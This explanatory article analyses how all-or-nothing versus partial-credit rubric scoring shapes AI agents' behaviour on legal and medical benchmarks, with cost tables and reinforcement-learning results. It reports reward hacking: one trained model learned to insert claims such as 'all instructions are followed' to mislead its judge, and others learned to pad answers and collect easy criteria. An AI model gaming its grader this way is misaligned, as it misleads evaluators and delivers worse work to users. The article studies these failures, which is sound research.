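An extra criterion is worth the same under both rules when p is about 77%, or about 93% with 57 criteria, as in Harvey's Crestview task. In each case, an extra criterion is worth more under all-or-nothing scoring when p is higher.

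Suppose an agent has an hour left and two unfinished memos with ten criteria each. The first memo fails one criterion, which would take the whole hour to fix. The second fails five, which would take 20 minutes each to fix.

| How the agent spends the hour | First memo | Second memo | Total partial credit | Total all-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the first memo | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
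| Fixes three faults in the second | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.7 | 0 |

If a person would need the same time as the agent for each repair, both choices leave 100 minutes of work. Partial credit favours the second choice only because its criteria are quicker to meet. All-or-nothing scoring favours the first because that choice produces a finished memo. It also gives the agent no reason to work on the second memo unless the agent can fix all five faults.

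Harvey tested a harness that had agents write notes after every few documents and continue from the notes instead of the full history. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* reports that this raised criterion pass rates by five to seven percentage points on 120 LAB tasks. The all-pass rate rose much more steeply, to 2.6 times its previous level for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 times for GPT-5.5. The change did little for Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model that struggled to write useful notes.

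### Leaving things out

An agent fails some criteria if it says nothing about their subject. One example is the school-pickup criterion, which 646 of 846 ShellBench attempts failed. The agent's plan has to cover a child's pickup between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, with a backup arranged in time. If the pickup is unresolved, the plan must not have the user take a work call. Missing files explain few of these failures. Koc and colleagues excluded attempts that had failed every criterion, and 634 of the remaining 834 still failed this one.

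Under all-or-nothing scoring, this criterion alone limits the task's pass rate to 24%. Under partial credit with equal weights, an agent that failed it would lose at most a fifth of the points. The all-or-nothing penalty is reasonable if the user is relying on the plan to get the child home, but less so if someone else has already agreed to do the pickup.

Other criteria reward an agent for leaving things out. In a task about replying to a clinic, the agent must not offer an appointment that clashes with the user's work or family commitments. An agent that offers no time at all meets this criterion, and under partial credit it earns a point even if the reply is useless. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it earns nothing unless the reply also meets every criterion that requires something useful.

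All-or-nothing scoring is therefore hard on agents that do too little. It is much less effective against agents that write too much.

### Writing too much

An agent that doesn't know which points the rubric requires can improve its chances by including everything that might be relevant. Under both rules, if the criteria check only whether certain points are present, an extra paragraph may turn a failure into a pass and can't do the reverse. When the work is nearly complete, all-or-nothing scoring gives the agent a stronger incentive to add the paragraph, because one missing point could lose it all credit for the task.

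*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how a partial-credit score changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer with both edits could therefore score higher than the original.

### The hallucination check in LAB-AA v1.1

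Long answers also give a model more opportunities to hallucinate, or invent facts. A rubric catches an invented fact only if a criterion covers it. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis therefore worked with Harvey to add a separate check for hallucinations to LAB-AA v1.1, the current version of its legal benchmark.

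The hallucination check compares each finished document with the task's source files. It classifies an error as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and as minor if it is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to 0. Otherwise, the score is the share of three judges who mark every criterion as passed.

| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
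|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |

Muse Spark meets more criteria than Astra for Law but has less than half its score. Both the all-pass rule and the hallucination check contribute to this gap. Muse Spark's missed criteria may be spread over more tasks, and the check may have cancelled passes on many tasks where Muse Spark met every criterion. The leaderboard doesn't include an all-pass rate without the check, so readers can't separate the two effects directly.

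A comparison with the Vals AI leaderboard, which has no such check, suggests that the check has a large effect on scores. Muse Wonder Full has an all-pass rate of 23.3% on the Vals AI leaderboard and 13.1% on v1.1, while GPT-6.2 Astra has 16.3% and 15.0%, so their order reverses. Each model's criterion pass rate differs by less than one percentage point between the two leaderboards. Muse Wonder Full, whose all-pass rate fell far more, had ten times as many material hallucinations as GPT-6.2 Astra. The leaderboards also use different harnesses and judges, so the check may not explain the whole change.

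The check also makes unnecessary claims risky. Suppose a memo with no hallucinations has a 30% chance of meeting every criterion, and the agent considers adding ten claims that each have a 2% chance of containing a material error. The chance that all ten are free of material errors is about 82%, so adding them would improve the expected score only if it raised the chance of meeting every criterion above about 37%. Without the check, any increase above 30% would improve the expected score.

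Accurate but irrelevant material does not lower the score. A memo could make a lawyer read 20 unnecessary pages to find the main risk and still get full marks. To discourage this, a rubric would need a criterion for relevance or length.

### Tokens, time and money

Neither rule counts the cost of producing the work. When Artificial Analysis launched the first version of its legal benchmark in July 2026, it published the resources each model used. The last column below divides the cost per task by the all-pass rate.

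| Model | All-pass rate | Output tokens per task | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 117,000 | 16.9 | $18.90 | $133 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 111,000 | 18.5 | $8.20 | $109 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.5% | 78,000 | 5.0 | $1.30 | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.0% | 179,000 | 22.8 | $11.80 | $236 |

Artificial Analysis concluded that the all-pass rate generally rises with the amount of work a model does per task. Sonnet, a clear exception, generated the most tokens of all 28 models but passed only 5% of tasks. The token counts include reasoning as well as answers, so they don't measure memo length.

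In the v1.1 results, Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium effort setting cost $9.67 per task, met 89.3% of criteria and scored 6.4%. At its maximum setting, it cost $39.84 per task, met 91.0% and scored 7.2%. For the extra $30 per task, it met roughly 110 more criteria across the benchmark but passed the equivalent of only one more task. Material hallucinations also rose from 0.56 to 0.75 per task, which may have offset some of the benefit.

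### Why rare passes give little training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

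With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens whenever all the attempts fail or all of them pass. If an agent's all-pass rate is a, and a group has k independent attempts at equally hard tasks, then:

share of groups with identical rewards = (1 − a)^k + a^k

For groups of eight attempts:

| All-pass rate | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

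If some tasks are harder than others, the share with identical rewards is even higher. Partial credit avoids much of this problem, because an attempt that meets 40 of 57 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 35, even though both fail under all-or-nothing scoring.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) directly compared the two rewards by training Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed requests, such as writing a hiking guide with the trails in a certain order and the headings in a certain style. The table shows the percentage of test responses that met every criterion.

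| Training reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The published average for the last row is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8.)

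The all-or-nothing reward produced the best average, perhaps partly because it matched the test, which also required every criterion to pass. *AdvancedIF* also suggests that errors in judging individual criteria may add noise to a partial reward. But partial credit scored eight points higher on instructions from earlier in a conversation, and on complex single requests the model trained with it did worse than before training. These uneven results make the overall ranking less convincing, and *AdvancedIF* calls the comparison preliminary.

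The original model already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts. If it did similarly well on the training prompts, few groups would have had identical rewards. Starting training with an all-or-nothing reward is much harder on long legal tasks.

The stricter reward did not prevent cheating either. Early in the project, the model learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers added a criterion against these statements and another requiring a complete response.

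### Learning to collect easy criteria

The main danger of a partial reward is that a model may learn to meet many easy criteria instead of the few that matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions with rewards that combined the criteria in different ways. It then scored the model on "coverage", using detailed rubrics like those used in training, and on "appropriateness", using separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

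| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Partial credit for each criterion | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Credit for each group of criteria, if all in the group pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One pass/fail verdict on the whole rubric | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Training with partial credit raised the model's score on the kind of rubric used in training but more than halved its score for appropriateness. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the original model's. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, because a version with answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

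The single verdict in the last row works much like an all-or-nothing reward. In about two-thirds of the groups, it gave every attempt the same reward, as expected when passes are rare. It still beat partial credit on both measures, so a weak training signal can be better than a strong one that rewards the wrong behaviour.

All the trained models in the table scored well below the original on appropriateness. The researchers' preferred method, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria into a few groups and gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. It scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. A version that allowed partial credit within each group scored about the same on appropriateness, at 36.3. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding each criterion separately, and strict pass/fail groups may not be necessary to avoid it.

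The effect also depends on the subject. With the ordinary partial reward, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in creative and other writing. These experiments involved single answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that work with files and tools.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in quality in medicine and science. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model improved most on completeness and on criteria that checked whether something was present, but its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

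Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this decline to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises how the reward combines the criteria. The explanations are compatible. Grouping criteria can stop a model from offsetting missing advice with easy points, but no way of combining criteria can penalise an invented fact that no criterion covers.

Poor judging makes either reward easier to exploit. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge in medical training, the share of newly passed criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. This is a particular concern for rewards that ask a judge for one verdict on a whole group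 of criteria, since the judge must notice any missing part.

### Training on legal tasks

Models can also learn useful habits from partial rewards. Harvey and its research partner Baseten trained Qwen3.5-9B for 40 steps with a reward based only on LAB's rubrics. The model's criterion pass rate on separate test tasks rose from 42.5% to 63.0%. It made 67% fewer keyword searches and read over 20% more text per attempt, much like the stronger models, which usually read whole documents. An all-or-nothing reward could hardly have started this improvement, because a model that meets 42.5% of criteria will almost never meet all 60.

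Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* gives a more detailed account of what a larger model, GLM-5.1, learned from reinforcement learning on LAB. Its criterion pass rate rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and its all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%. Harvey traced some of the newly passed criteria to three changes in behaviour:

| Change | Criteria that went from fail to pass |
|---|---|
| More exact figures and calculations | 243 |
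| Always producing the requested file | 185 |
| Fewer invented facts and sources | 70 |

These are real improvements to the work. Hallucinations also declined, even though the reward did not explicitly penalise them. The model ranked first by criterion pass rate but second to Claude Opus 4.8 by all-pass rate. This is consistent with training having improved results on individual criteria more than on complete memos, though a difference of one place is weak evidence.

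Another approach is to use full passes as training examples. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, Harvey and Baseten had "teacher" models work on each task until they produced a document that met every criterion. The teachers could see the rubric, which made full passes easier to obtain. Qwen then learned to imitate those attempts, so it didn't have to produce a rare full pass itself before learning from one.

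Training rewards can also combine the two rules. With the half-and-half formula that TheAgentCompany uses, one more passed criterion has an expected value of:

0.5/n + 0.5 × (chance that all the others pass)

With 57 criteria, even a hopeless memo gains about 0.009 from each improvement, while the last missing criterion is worth about 0.51.

A rubric can also gate the score on its most important criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Other answers get a weighted partial score. Shi and colleagues also recommend combining gates with partial credit for training.

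Harvey's research preview describes the reward it used for Tenet, a legal model based on Kimi K3. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score. Counting whole issues makes it harder to earn points from scattered details. A small term favours shorter documents among attempts at the same task, to counter the incentive to write too much. Harvey also has the judge regrade groups when their scores are nearly tied, so that random judging differences have less influence on training.

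The training partner, Fireworks AI, reports that Tenet's all-pass rate on LAB was 19.7%, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. The cost per task rose from $5.62 to $5.92. Tenet also improved from 58.8% to 74.0% on a separate set of corporate law tasks not seen in training, so it learned more than how to satisfy LAB's rubrics. These results show that the full training method worked, but Harvey reports no results for a version trained without the bonus or the length term, so it isn't clear how much either contributed.
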